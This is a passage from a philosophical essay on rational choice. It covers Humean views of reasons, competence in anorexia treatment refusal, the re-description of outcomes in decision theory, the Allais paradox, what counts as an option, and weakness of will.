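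Parfit and Scanlon could agree on everything about this man except what to call him. Both can say that the pain gives him a reason to choose Wednesday and that he fails to respond to it. Street disagrees with Parfit about more than the word, because she denies that the man has missed a reason. The drinker's case raises the same question about reasons. The argument in his defence concluded that if his ranking and options are taken as given, there is nothing left to criticise. If people have reasons that don't depend on their desires, this conclusion is false even if we use "irrational" as Scanlon does. A friend could grant that the drinker is perfectly rational and still tell him he is giving up too much for an hour in a bar.

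The friend might then have to explain why a reason that doesn't move the drinker is a reason for *him*. Hubin thinks Humeans have an advantage here, since they derive reasons from desires, which already move people. An anti-Humean can say that the drinker would be moved if he were fully rational. But as Christine Korsgaard pointed out, defenders of any theory can say this about whatever they count as a reason.

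### Thinness and survival in anorexia

Doctors sometimes face a patient who seems to understand her situation but has preferences that will probably kill her. For *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa*, Tan, Hope and colleagues (2006) interviewed ten girls and young women aged 13 to 21 diagnosed with anorexia, along with eight sets of parents. The patients also took the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool, a standard test of whether someone can make decisions about treatment, which covers understanding, appreciation, reasoning and the ability to express a choice. Vollmann's commentary on the study, *But I Don't Feel It* (2006), points out that anorexia could affect the patients' thinking without stopping them from doing well on the test.

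The patients said that their values had changed. Some had come to care about avoiding weight gain above all else, and *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa*, which draws on this research, says that patients may come to value being thin more than life itself. Jefferson reports in *'Terminal Anorexia', treatment refusal and decision making capacity* that one participant knew the medical facts but didn't believe that she could actually die. Hume could have criticised her for her false belief, but he would have had no grounds to criticise a patient who fully believed that she could die and still put thinness first.

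Many patients don't have a settled ranking of this kind. Hope, Tan and colleagues (2013) interviewed patients aged 15 to 26 for *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity* and found serious inner conflict and unstable preferences. Anxiety could also drive a decision that the patient justified on other grounds. In another interview study, *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?*, a patient called Laura said of her great passion in life, "I let food and thinness get in the way". She resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and a critic can appeal to her own values without saying that thinness is bad to want.

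Jefferson distinguishes patients who are too afraid of gaining weight to go through with treatment from patients who refuse it because they care more about thinness than about death. The second group is the closest real counterpart to Parfit's man. Jennifer Radden argues that their desires can be coherent and consistent, so anyone who denies their competence must be imposing outside values on them.

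Tan and colleagues agree that doctors shouldn't dictate values, and they try to avoid this by asking where a value came from. If a patient didn't have it before she became ill, and it clearly arises from the disorder, they don't regard it as authentically hers, and they treat a decision based on it as suspect. Jefferson doubts that doctors can always separate the patient from her illness, especially when she has been ill for years and identifies with it. Jefferson thinks a doctor who overrides such a patient would be more honest to say he is doing it for her good.

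Showing that a value came from an illness is not enough to show that it is irrational. A man who has a heart attack may afterward care more about his family and less about his job, and few people would count the heart attack as a reason to reject his new values. Doctors also cannot cite a diagnosis as independent evidence against a patient's ranking if they based the diagnosis partly on that ranking. Evans, in *Medical Paternalism, Anorexia Nervosa, and the Problem of Pathological Values*, notes that the label "pathological" comes from the same psychiatric system whose right to overrule patients is in question.

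Perhaps, then, these patients merely have extreme preferences, which is how Caplan sees much of mental illness. Evans compares them with a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. Both may be legally competent adults acting on deep, longstanding commitments about what is worth dying for. The comparison isn't exact, though. The Witness thinks a transfusion would deprive him of the afterlife, and if he were right, refusing it would make sense to almost anyone. A patient who values thinness above survival needn't have any belief that would make her preference seem sensible to others.

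Doctors don't agree about such patients either. In the survey *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, about 72% of psychiatrists agreed at least slightly that anorexia almost certainly compromised the competence of a fictional patient who could understand the risks. About 23% disagreed. In *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, Takimoto (2022) presented a different case to physicians who treat eating disorders. Only 23% in Japan, 32% in the United Kingdom and 35% in the United States said that patients with anorexia lack the capacity to decide. Physicians who said so gave more weight to the patients' pathological values.

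These surveys concern whether a patient may refuse treatment, not whether her ranking is rational. An anti-Humean can think that a patient is badly mistaken about what matters and that doctors must still respect her refusal. A court may also let a patient stop treatment for reasons that don't depend on her judgment. Jefferson describes a British case in which a court found that a 19-year-old woman with anorexia lacked capacity, but let her stop treatment because it was unlikely to work.

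Describing a patient's ranking of thinness above survival as "ill" and "extreme", even correctly, doesn't settle whether she has good reason for it. If she understands the risks and her ranking is steady, a critic who calls it irrational has to claim, much as Parfit does about pain, that survival gives her a stronger reason than thinness does, whatever she cares about.

He might hope that the views of recovered patients will settle the matter. Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010), in *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, note that patients can later change their minds about compulsory treatment. By itself, this is no better evidence than Joe's regret about the cake, since the patient may have acquired different values. But starvation makes anorexic thinking harder to escape, and some psychological symptoms improve when patients regain weight. This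 is some reason to trust what a patient thinks after she recovers. A Humean can accept that reason because it concerns the state she was in when she formed her ranking.

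## How finely outcomes may be described

Moderate Humeans criticise choices that conflict with one another, but not single preferences. Whether two choices conflict depends on what the person was choosing between. The man in the bar drinks when his menu is {drink, go home} and goes home when the bar adds lemonade. No ranking fits both choices if a drink is the same outcome on both evenings.

Suppose he denies that it is. When the bar serves only alcohol, he says, a drink is the price of sitting with his friends. When it also serves lemonade, which he can't stand, having a drink means that he came for the alcohol, and that would shame him. Where we saw one outcome he sees two, and he ranks them like this:

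drinking as the price of company ≻ going home ≻ drinking for the alcohol

With lemonade at the bottom, this ranking fits what he does on both evenings.

Philosophers call this move *re-description*, or reindividuation. It splits one outcome into several by adding detail, such as what the person turned down. The man's story may be an honest account of what he cares about, or it may be an excuse. John Broome argues that a moderate Humean has no grounds for refusing any re-description, and so can't remain a moderate.

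### Maurice

In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome gives the example of a man called Maurice. Maurice chooses staying at home over visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and Rome over mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home instead. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over mountaineering, since visiting Rome is a cultured thing to do.

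| Menu | He takes | If "home" is one outcome | If "home" is two outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| home, Rome | home | home ≻ Rome | home, having refused Rome ≻ Rome |
| Rome, mountains | Rome | Rome ≻ mountains | Rome ≻ mountains |
| mountains, home | mountains | mountains ≻ home | mountains ≻ home, having refused the mountains |

The preferences in the third column form a cycle. Those in the last column form an ordinary ranking, with one kind of stay at home at the top and the other at the bottom:

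home, having refused Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountains ≻ home, having refused the mountains

Maurice's explanation sounds reasonable, so someone who thinks that rational preferences must be transitive has a motive to accept the longer descriptions. Without them, Maurice is a counterexample to that view.

### Why re-description can rescue any choices

Maurice split one outcome. If we may split every outcome, we can make any choices at all fit a ranking.

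Take any choice function C that picks at least one option from every menu. Replace each option x on a menu S with the pair (x, S), which means "x, taken from S". Then let

u(x, S) = 1 if x is in C(S), and u(x, S) = 0 if it isn't.

On every menu, the pairs with utility 1 are exactly those that the agent is willing to take. So for every S,

C(S) = {x in S : u(x, S) ≥ u(y, S) for every y in S}.

The ranking of pairs by these numbers is complete and transitive, and the agent always chooses what ranks highest. Every choice function therefore maximises some utility function over pairs.

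Without re-description, some ranking always fits the choices from one menu exactly, but choices from two menus can conflict. Re-description prevents this because no pair appears on more than one menu. It also removes the conflict between the purchases of the shopper who bought inconsistent amounts of apples and bread, because two apples and four loaves at the first week's prices are now a different outcome from the same groceries at the second week's prices.

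If transitivity applies only to outcomes described this finely, it doesn't forbid any pattern of choices. A defender of transitivity who excuses Maurice this way must therefore excuse everyone else too.

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, illustrates the problem with an investor called Herb, whose only aim is a higher return. Herb buys Fiat shares when the alternative is Renault, Renault when the alternative is Volkswagen, and Volkswagen when the alternative is Fiat. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen, and of buying Volkswagen when he could have Renault, but he likes the idea of Fiat when the alternative is Renault. He can copy Maurice:

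Fiat, having refused Renault ≻ Renault ≻ Volkswagen ≻ Fiat, having refused Volkswagen

Maurice can at least explain why staying at home is worse if he has refused the mountains, but Herb can't say what makes a Fiat share worse if he has turned down a Volkswagen share for it.

### Broome's argument

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs Broome's argument in order to criticise it. Slightly rearranged, it goes like this:

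1. A moderate Humean holds that no single preference is irrational, but that intransitive preferences are.
2. If people may split outcomes however they like, any choices fit a transitive ranking.
3. So transitivity can rule out some choices only if there is a rule about which differences between outcomes may matter.
4. Under any such rule, there will be pairs of outcomes between which a rational person can't have a preference.
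5. Somebody who does prefer one outcome in such a pair is then irrational because of what she prefers, however well it fits with her other preferences.
6. A moderate Humean can't accept this. She must either do without the rule, and let people choose in any pattern they like, or stop being a Humean.

Broome gives up Humeanism. He offers two forms of the rule that he thinks we need.

Under the *principle of individuation*, we should count two outcomes as different if the difference between them could justify a preference, and as one outcome otherwise. If it isn't rational for Herb to care what else was on offer, "Fiat, having refused Renault" and "Fiat, having refused Volkswagen" are one outcome. He is then back to preferring Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat.

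Under the *requirement of indifference*, Herb may split outcomes as finely as he likes, but he must be indifferent between two outcomes unless they differ in a way that makes a preference rational. He ranks one Fiat outcome at the top and the other at the bottom, so by transitivity he prefers the first to the second, which the requirement forbids.

Herb is irrational under both forms, and a moderate Humean has trouble with both. The principle of individuation doesn't directly classify any preference as irrational, but we can't apply it to Herb without first deciding whether it would be rational for him to care about the other shares on the list.

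Broome's rule is quite modest, since it lets Herb like or dislike Fiat and forbids him only from caring which share he turned down. But Parfit criticised the man who chose the Tuesday operation in much the same way, by denying that the day of the week is a reason to prefer one pain to another. A moderate Humean who accepts Broome's rule would have to explain why she can't also accept a rule about Tuesdays.

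### Which differences justify a preference

Broome uses the term *justifier* for a difference that makes a preference rational. As Filipović explains, Broome connects justifiers with goodness. If staying at home really is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, it is worse than staying at home when the alternative is Rome, so Maurice can rationally rank the two differently.

Filipović then gives Maurice a different reason for the same choices. Maurice now expects that if he stays at home, he will watch a documentary about mountains. He correctly predicts that he would feel silly watching it after refusing to climb a mountain, but not after refusing to go to Rome.

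It's hard to say whether this feeling is a justifier. If it is, we need to explain why Maurice's embarrassment counts and Herb's hatred of certain shares doesn't, since both are unpleasant feelings caused by the alternatives. If it isn't, Maurice can ask why he should ignore something that would spoil his time at home. We might ask whether the feeling makes the outcome worse, but people who disagree about whether Maurice may care about it will probably disagree about that too.

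Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, would drop the rule altogether. Suppose that rationality requires indifference between x and y, but a woman prefers x and would pay to get it. Under Broome's principle, x and y must have the same utility, so she fails to maximise her utility when she pays. Schwarz finds this description unhelpful. The woman's desire for x is irrational, but she is doing exactly what she should do given that desire.

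Schwarz accepts that any behaviour can then fit a utility function. He thinks it should, because for any behaviour we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in that way. That is a reasonable account of what utility functions are for, but it doesn't help the moderate Humean, who wanted to criticise Herb's preferences for failing to fit together. If Schwarz is right, they can be made to fit, and anyone who still wants to criticise Herb must criticise what he wants.

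### Preferences nobody could act on

Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, sees "very strong attractions" in Humeanism and tries to save it. His reply, as Filipović and Mamou set it out, starts from the fact that nobody could offer Maurice a choice between the mountains and "home, having refused Rome". If Maurice stays at home when the mountains are on offer, he has refused the mountains rather than Rome. So his choices can't show how he ranks these two outcomes. The proof about pairs relies on this, because it assigns utilities to outcomes from different menus whether or not the agent ranks them that way.

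Dreier thinks we can ask. Maurice can imagine staying at home without any cowardice in it, and consider whether he would like that more than mountaineering. Dreier calls the answer a *non-practical* preference, because Maurice could never act on it. If he would like it more, his preferences pass the test. If he would still rather be in the mountains, he has a cycle that the longer descriptions don't remove:

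home, having refused Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountains ≻ home, having refused Rome

A man might make all of Maurice's choices without noticing that they form a cycle, or without caring what he had refused. Dreier would call that man irrational and Maurice rational.

The dean's job candidate would also fail the test. She prefers contract A to B and B to C for the rank, and C to A for the money. If rank and money are all she cares about, contract A is worth the same to her whichever contract she turned down for it. She can't honestly count it as two different outcomes, so her preferences are still cyclic.

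If this works, step 3 of Broome's argument is false. We can use transitivity to criticize a person's choices by looking at which differences matter to her, without a rule about which differences are allowed to matter. Broome would still be right that every pattern of choices is rational for somebody. Mamou quotes him as concluding that the moderate Humean must allow "any pattern of practical preferences whatsoever", where practical preferences are those a person could act on. The moderate Humean can allow this and still say that a particular person who chooses in a given pattern is irrational.

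Only someone who takes preferences to be states of mind can give this reply. An economist who defines preference by choice can't make sense of a preference between outcomes that nobody could choose between. (Leonard Savage's decision theory already includes some options that are rarely available, as Filipović points out, such as an act with the same outcome whatever the world is like.)

Mamou argues that Dreier's test, which asks about home and the mountains, is neither necessary nor sufficient for showing that someone is rational. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She takes the mountains over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over the mountains because she loves the city. But she takes home over Rome because she gets homesick in Italy when she could have stayed at home. As far as we know, she would rather ski than stay at home whatever else she had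 refused. She therefore fails the test that Maurice passes, but her choices seem just as reasonable.

Alanis is like Mauricette, except that if asked, she says she would enjoy "home, having refused Rome" more than skiing, because she would be relieved not to be homesick in Rome. She therefore passes the test. Mamou thinks this doesn't justify her choices, since she is moved by the relation between Rome and home, which the question wasn't about.

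Dreier could answer that we asked Mauricette about the wrong outcome. For her it is Rome that needs splitting:

Rome, having refused the mountains ≻ mountains ≻ home ≻ Rome, having refused home

If she has this ranking, her choices are consistent. Mamou anticipates this answer and objects that people would then have to check all their imaginary preferences before claiming to be rational. Even with three options offered two at a time, there are six outcomes of the form "x, having refused y" and fifteen comparisons between them, only three of which anyone could offer her. But this seems to be a problem for someone who has to prove she is rational. Mauricette's preferences can be consistent without her checking them, just as her beliefs can. Alanis is an even weaker counterexample, because all her preferences can fit into one ranking if she splits both Rome and home.

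Filipović worries instead that Herb could pass too. Herb may well prefer "Fiat, having refused Renault" to Volkswagen, and have all the other non-practical preferences he needs. Filipović says that adding these preferences doesn't make Herb's choices any less circular.

The example can be read in two ways, however. If Herb wants only returns, he has no reason of his own to treat one Fiat share differently from another. A moderate Humean can then criticise him for choosing poor means to his end, a criticism Hume's followers have always allowed. If he also hates owning Fiat after refusing Volkswagen, and would give up some return to avoid it, he has a second aim. This aim is strange, but a Humean who sees nothing irrational in preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger can hardly object to it.

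### What the agent cares about

Philip Pettit also thinks the right description of an outcome depends on the agent. He thinks people want outcomes because of their properties. In Mamou's illustration, John wants to go to the cinema tonight, but going would disappoint his mother, who wants to spend time with him. John both wants to go and doesn't want to, which makes sense because he wants to see the film but doesn't want to disappoint her. One rule based on Pettit's idea is that two outcomes are different if they differ in some property that the agent wants or wants to avoid. Maurice wants to avoid cowardice, so staying at home is a different outcome for him when it is cowardly than when it isn't.

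In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) doubt that this is a separate rule. The properties a person wants are her reasons for her preferences, so looking for those properties should lead to the same descriptions as asking what she prefers. The rule also doesn't limit which properties she may want or want to avoid. Herb, for example, wants to avoid the property "bought after refusing Volkswagen".

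Mamou would separate decision theory from the theory of how to represent choices. When decision theorists discuss a bet on the colour of a ball, they describe the outcomes as sums of money. They assume the agent doesn't also enjoy looking at red balls, because the description should have included that if she did. Mamou thinks every decision problem comes with the assumption that its description includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice therefore can't claim both that three outcomes are enough and that he needs four. He is irrational if three are enough, but not if he needs four. Decision theory doesn't settle which claim is true, and neither does moderate Humeanism, which is about preferences between outcomes already described. Mamou rejects step 6 of Broome's argument because a moderate Humean can leave the rule to the theory of how to represent choices.

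Mamou makes a large concession in admitting that an anti-Humean argument might succeed within that other theory. If, under the theory of representation, Herb may not count his two Fiat outcomes as different, however much he cares about the difference, then the theory limits what he may rationally care about. If any difference the agent cares about is enough to distinguish outcomes, then, as Filipović points out, the same interests that produced a strange ranking will also produce outcomes that make the ranking consistent. The moderate Humean can accept this only if she agrees with Dreier that some people don't care about the differences that would make their rankings consistent.

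Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory may seem to avoid the problem, because in it the value of an outcome doesn't depend on how finely we divide it. If H is staying at home and C is looking like a coward,

value of H = (value of H without C) × (probability of no C, given H) + (value of H with C) × (probability of C, given H).

Suppose that for Maurice staying at home without cowardice is worth 10, Rome 6, the mountains 4 and staying at home like a coward 0. If he had to commit himself to staying at home before he knew which trip he would be refusing, and thought each equally likely, home would be worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. It would rank below Rome and above the mountains, so his preferences would not form a cycle. But once he knows which trip he is refusing, home is worth 10 if the trip is to Rome and 0 if it is to the mountains. Mamou points out that we still need to know whether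 the offer of "home" meant one of these or their average, and the formula does not determine this.

### Giving up transitivity as a universal rule

Filipović would reject the longer descriptions. He describes outcomes as things that a person could be offered, exchange and end up with, whatever else was available. Two outcomes can still differ in their history, since $100 that a person stole is different from $100 that somebody gave her. But Maurice's staying at home is the same outcome whichever trip he refused, and the refused trip belongs among his reasons. His preferences are then intransitive, and Filipović concludes that rational people don't always need transitive preferences.

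One advantage of these descriptions is that they match what people trade. A money pump works on Maurice however he describes his evenings, since whoever runs it trades only trips and time at home. Another advantage is that we no longer need a universal rule about justifiers. Filipović doubts that there could be one, because whether a refusal is cowardly, and how much that matters, depends on the society Maurice lives in. Under Broome's rule, two people could have the same preferences for the same reasons, and one could be rational and the other irrational because they live in different societies.

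Filipović suggests replacing universal axioms with standards that vary with the situation. He draws on the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who judges a decision rule by its accuracy and efficiency in a given environment. Maurice, for example, might find all three of his options acceptable and take the first one he is offered. He would then decide quickly and never cycle through the options, even though his preferences are still cyclic.

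This defends Maurice without making transitivity trivial, but it leaves open where transitivity applies. Filipović proposes that people may have intransitive preferences when two or more considerations bear on different pairs of options. He grants that we still have to work out which rules suit which situations. Until then, it isn't clear that his proposal separates Maurice from Herb. In one version of the story, Herb thinks Italian shares will do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. That consideration applies to Fiat and Volkswagen but not to Fiat and Renault, so Herb's preferences also depend on the pair. To deny him the exemption, we would have to judge his reason a bad one, and Filipović hoped to avoid making that kind of judgement about outcomes.

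### The smaller apple

Sen used good manners to make a similar point about consistency. In Mamou's version, a friend lets you choose between two pieces of fruit and keeps the other for herself. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But if the choice is between the two apples, you politely take the small one. Your choices form a cycle. We can remove it by including what you leave your friend:

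big apple, leaving an orange ≻ orange ≻ small apple ≻ big apple, leaving a small one

This re-description is easier to accept than Herb's. You can say what is wrong with taking the big apple, and if a friend asked you Dreier's question, you would quickly answer that you would rather have the big one if manners didn't matter.

Sen also gives a version with cake, in which a guest takes the middle of three slices but takes the smallest if someone removes the largest. Like the woman who traded pain for money, she violates the principle about removing options, because she rejects the middle slice even though it is still available. Baccelli and Mongin consider re-describing the slices, either by including what each leaves for the other guests or by calling them "largest" and "next to largest". They object that either way the principle survives only because it no longer applies to her. They want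 a re-description to connect with a theory that explains what she does.

The economists Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura supply such a theory by adding a norm that specifies which options are forbidden on each menu. In this case, good manners forbid only the largest slice. The guest takes the largest slice that manners permit, which is the middle one of three and the smaller one of two. The principle about removing options, adapted to this theory, would apply only to options that the norm still permits.

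Baccelli and Mongin are disappointed that even this version has no bearing on Sen's guest, since manners forbid her to take the middle slice once it is the largest. But it constrains other guests. Suppose a guest is offered four slices, numbered from smallest to largest, and takes slice 2, but takes slice 1 when slice 4 is removed. She violates the principle, because manners permitted slice 2 both times, and every slice they permitted from the three was also permitted from the four. We can criticise her without describing the slices more finely or deciding whether politeness matters.

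But the norm has to come from somewhere other than her choices. If we let f(S) be whatever she didn't take from S, then she always takes exactly what the norm permits, and the principle again forbids nothing.

In another of Sen's examples, the menu changes what a woman believes. An acquaintance invites her to tea, and she would rather go than stay away. Then he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, and she stays away. She had taken "tea" to mean tea somewhere probably respectable, and now she takes it to mean tea with someone who keeps cocaine. A moderate Humean can readily accept this re-description, because her beliefs have changed and everyone agrees that beliefs affect what people take their options to be. Maurice's case is different, because he learns nothing about his home from being offered a mountaineering trip.

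### The Allais choices

Re-description also comes up in choices between gambles. Expected utility theory ranks gambles by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais proposed two choices that seem reasonable but don't fit this theory. Mongin (2019) emphasises in *The Allais paradox* that Allais was arguing about "the rational man", not the "real man".

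The prizes are in millions of francs. Someone draws one ball from an urn with 100 numbered balls:

| Gamble | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Q₁ | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| P₂ | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Q₂ | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought a prudent person might choose P₁ over Q₁, because P₁ guarantees a fortune and Q₁ carries a 1% risk of getting nothing. She might also choose Q₂ over P₂, because Q₂ offers a much bigger prize and its chance of getting nothing is only slightly higher (90% rather than 89%).

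If she prefers P₁ to Q₁ and maximises expected utility, then

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0), so 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

If she prefers Q₂ to P₂, then

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0), so 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100).

The two results contradict each other. Her choices also violate Savage's *sure-thing principle*. If two gambles pay the same on some balls, changing that shared payment shouldn't affect which gamble she prefers. P₁ and Q₁ both pay 100 on balls 12 to 100. Changing that payment to 0 turns them into P₂ and Q₂, and her preference reverses.

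The re-description is that getting nothing from Q₁ isn't the same as getting nothing from Q₂. With Q₁ she had a 99% chance of becoming rich, so if ball 11 comes up she will be bitterly disappointed. With Q₂ she expected to get nothing. Suppose that u(0) = 0, u(100) = 10 and u(500) = 12, and that nothing with bitter disappointment is worth −20. Then:

- P₁ is worth 10.
- Q₁ is worth 0.10 × 12 + 0.89 × 10 + 0.01 × (−20) = 9.9.
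- P₂ is worth 0.11 × 10 = 1.1.
- Q₂ is worth 0.10 × 12 = 1.2.

She now maximises expected utility by choosing as Allais suggested. Mongin and Baccelli (2020) say in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* that Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* largely endorses this strategy.

Baccelli and Mongin think the appeal to disappointment looks better than it is, because it mentions a bad feeling in one place and ignores it elsewhere. Some defenders appeal instead to regret, which compares what a person got with what the other gamble would have paid on the same ball. Someone who chooses Q₁ will regret it if ball 11 comes up, but someone who chooses P₁ will also feel some regret if one of the first ten balls comes up, since she could have had 500. With the utilities above, her greatest possible regret is 12 − 10 = 2 if she chooses P₁ and 10 − 0 =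 10 if she chooses Q₁. The figures for P₂ and Q₂ are the same, because the gambles in each pair differ only on the first eleven balls. Someone who wants to minimize her greatest possible regret will therefore choose P₁ and P₂, which isn't the pattern Allais suggested.

Disappointment is a better explanation because it depends on how a person's outcome compares with what she expected from her own gamble. Q₁ pays 139 million on average and Q₂ pays 50 million, so getting nothing from Q₁ is more disappointing. If falling short by 139 million lowers her utility by 20 units, and falling short by 50 million or less doesn't lower it, we get the numbers above without any ad hoc adjustment.

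But this theory conflicts with the sure-thing principle if we describe outcomes only in money. When balls 12 to 100 pay less, she expects less, so ball 11 disappoints her less. If we include the disappointment in the outcomes, Q₁ and Q₂ no longer have the same outcome on ball 11, so the principle doesn't apply to her pair of choices. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that we can't both explain the choices and save the principle in a way that matters. They are more favourable to re-description in Daniel Ellsberg's paradox about unknown probabilities, where theorists also describe more fully what the agent is uncertain about.

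Schwarz replies that outcomes should not be described in terms of money by default. Economists who want to predict demand need a utility function over goods and money, and re-describing outcomes makes that harder. But philosophers who want to know how someone should act, given everything she cares about, have no reason to leave out her disappointment. He thinks the dispute is largely verbal, because the two sides mean different things by "utility".

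Whether the woman is irrational, though, depends on facts about her, which neither side can settle by choosing how to describe the outcomes. With the utilities above, Q₁ is worth less than P₁ only if getting nothing and being disappointed has a utility below −10. The disappointment would have to be worse for her than 100 million francs would be good. She can defend both choices if she would mind that much, but otherwise she needs some other defence.

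## What counts as an option

Re-description changes what the drinker's options are worth to him, but his critics also need to know which options he had. So far they have assumed that he could either drink or go home. If he couldn't go home, drinking was his only option, so it ranked highest whatever he preferred. In that case he didn't choose badly, however bad his situation was, and he wasn't weak-willed, because he wasn't free to leave.

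Decision theory ranks options without telling us what they are. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, makes this point with the usual formula for the expected utility of a proposition A,

EU(A) = P(O₁ | A) × U(O₁) + P(O₂ | A) × U(O₂) + …,

where O₁, O₂ and so on are the possible outcomes, and P(O₁ | A) is how likely the agent thinks the first of them is if A is true. We can apply the formula to any proposition at all. "Someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago" has a very high expected utility, but it would be silly to say that Hedden ought to bring it about. We need a separate rule for which propositions are options.

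### Professor Procrastinate

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a well-known test case for such rules in "Oughts, Options, and Actualism" (1986). An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best thing he could do is accept and write the review. If he accepted, nothing would prevent him from writing it, but he would keep putting it off and never do it. Accepting and not writing the review would be worse than declining, because the editor could have asked somebody else.

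Suppose that accepting and writing is worth 10, declining 5, and accepting without writing 0. If his options are whatever is physically possible for him, accepting and writing is one of them, since he has the time and the knowledge. It is the best option, so he ought to accept.

Now suppose his options are whatever he would do if he decided to. If he decided today to accept and write, he would accept but he wouldn't write. His only options are then to decline or to accept without writing, so he ought to decline. If he accepts anyway, writing may become an option later, because on any given afternoon he would write if he decided to. A critic could then blame him every afternoon for not writing and still think he should have declined.

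Jackson and Pargetter also think that he ought not to accept, given what he would go on to do. But they hold that he ought to accept and write, since he could do both.

The man in the bar has a similar choice at five o'clock if he considers meeting his friends there, drinking one lemonade and leaving. That is physically possible, and it would be a better evening than going straight home. But if he would end up drinking alcohol, a friend who bases advice on what the man would actually do should tell him to stay away from the bar.

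### Options as decisions

Hedden thinks a person's options are only the decisions she can make. He describes a hiker who comes to a raging creek. She can ford it, look for an easier crossing upstream, or turn back. Fording it, which means getting across, would be best. But the water is fast and reaches mid-thigh, and she seriously doubts she can do it. Hedden says it would be bizarre to call her irrational for not fording the creek.

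Suppose that getting across is worth 10, going upstream 6 and being swept away −50, and that Jane gives herself an 80% chance of getting across if she decides to ford the creek. The expected utility of fording it is 10, because the formula covers only cases in which she fords it, and in those she isn't swept away. The expected utility of *deciding* to ford it is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2, which is less than 6, so she should go upstream if her options are decisions.

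Hedden wants options to meet three conditions:

1. The agent is able to take each of her options.
2. She believes that she is able to.
3. Anyone with the same beliefs and desires has the same options.

He supports the third condition by imagining that Jane has a double, with the same beliefs and desires, who stands at her own creek but couldn't in fact cross it. Neither woman can tell which of the two she is, so it would help neither of them if Jane ought to ford the creek and her double ought to turn back.

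Hedden attributes to Richard Jeffrey and David Lewis the view that options are simply what the agent can do. Schwarz thinks this attribution is mistaken, and Jeffrey's words give him some support. Jeffrey described an option as something the agent "can be sure is true, if he wishes it to be true". Jane can't be sure of getting across, so getting across isn't an option for her by that description.

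Decisions meet all three conditions if what people can decide depends only on what they believe and want. Hedden cites Michael Bratman's view that a person can decide to do something as long as she doesn't believe the decision would be ineffective. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle supports this view. Somebody offers you a large sum if you decide now to drink a toxin in an hour. The toxin would make you ill for a while, but you get the money for deciding, whether or not you drink it. It seems you can't win the money, because you know you would change your mind before drinking.

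Procrastinate's choice should now depend on how likely he thinks he is to follow through. If he thinks he has a 30% chance of carrying out a decision to accept and write, that decision is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3, which is less than the 5 he gets by declining. He should accept only if he puts the chance above 50%. If he is wrongly convinced that he will write this time, by Hedden's standard he should accept, even though he would do better to decline.

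The drinker could use Hedden's account to defend himself. If he believes that he would turn back to the bar however firmly he decided to go home, then on Bratman's view he can't decide to go home, and going home is no longer one of his options. This seems to let him escape criticism too easily, by persuading himself that he is helpless. Hedden can answer that the man is still at fault for the belief if he has no good reason to hold it. When someone acts sensibly on a bad belief, Hedden would criticise the belief and not the act.

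A more serious difficulty is that what a person can decide may not depend only on his beliefs and desires. Imagine somebody has secretly put a device in the man's brain that would stop him if he were about to decide to go home. He never comes close to deciding that, so the device never does anything. Another man has the same beliefs and desires but no device, so he can decide to go home, while the first man can't. Hedden would have to say either that some options are things the agent can't do or that people with the same beliefs and desires can have different options.

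A strong craving might work like the device. The man's legs are fine and the door is open, so he would get home if he decided to, but the craving might keep him from deciding to. Going home is then an option if his options are the things he would do if he decided to do them, but not if they are the decisions he can make.

Douglas Portmore's *What Are Our Options?* limits a person's options to actions that are "scrupulously securable". Roughly, these are the actions she would carry out if she now had the attitudes that her reasons call for. Accepting and writing is therefore an option for Procrastinate if and only if he would write the review once he properly appreciated how much it mattered.

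### Weakness and compulsion

Gary Watson doubted the usual distinction between weakness of will and compulsion. In "Skepticism about Weakness of Will" (1977), he describes a woman who takes a drink although it will make her unfit to meet her obligations. If she thinks the drink is worth it, she is reckless. If she drinks against her own judgment, most people would call her weak if she could have resisted and compulsive if she couldn't.

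Watson asks why the weak woman didn't resist, if she was able to. If she chose not to, she presumably thought that resisting wasn't worth the trouble, which makes her reckless rather than weak. If she tried but not hard enough, either she thought that more effort wasn't worth it, which again makes her reckless, or she misjudged how much effort she needed, which is a different fault from weakness. Watson concludes that she was unable to resist. In his view, weak people give in to desires that they could have resisted if they had developed normal self-control, while compulsive people have desires that would defeat even normal self-control.

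If Watson is right, a weak-willed drinker couldn't have gone home this evening. Critics could then blame the drinker for never having learned self-control, but they couldn't claim that he chose wrongly by staying.

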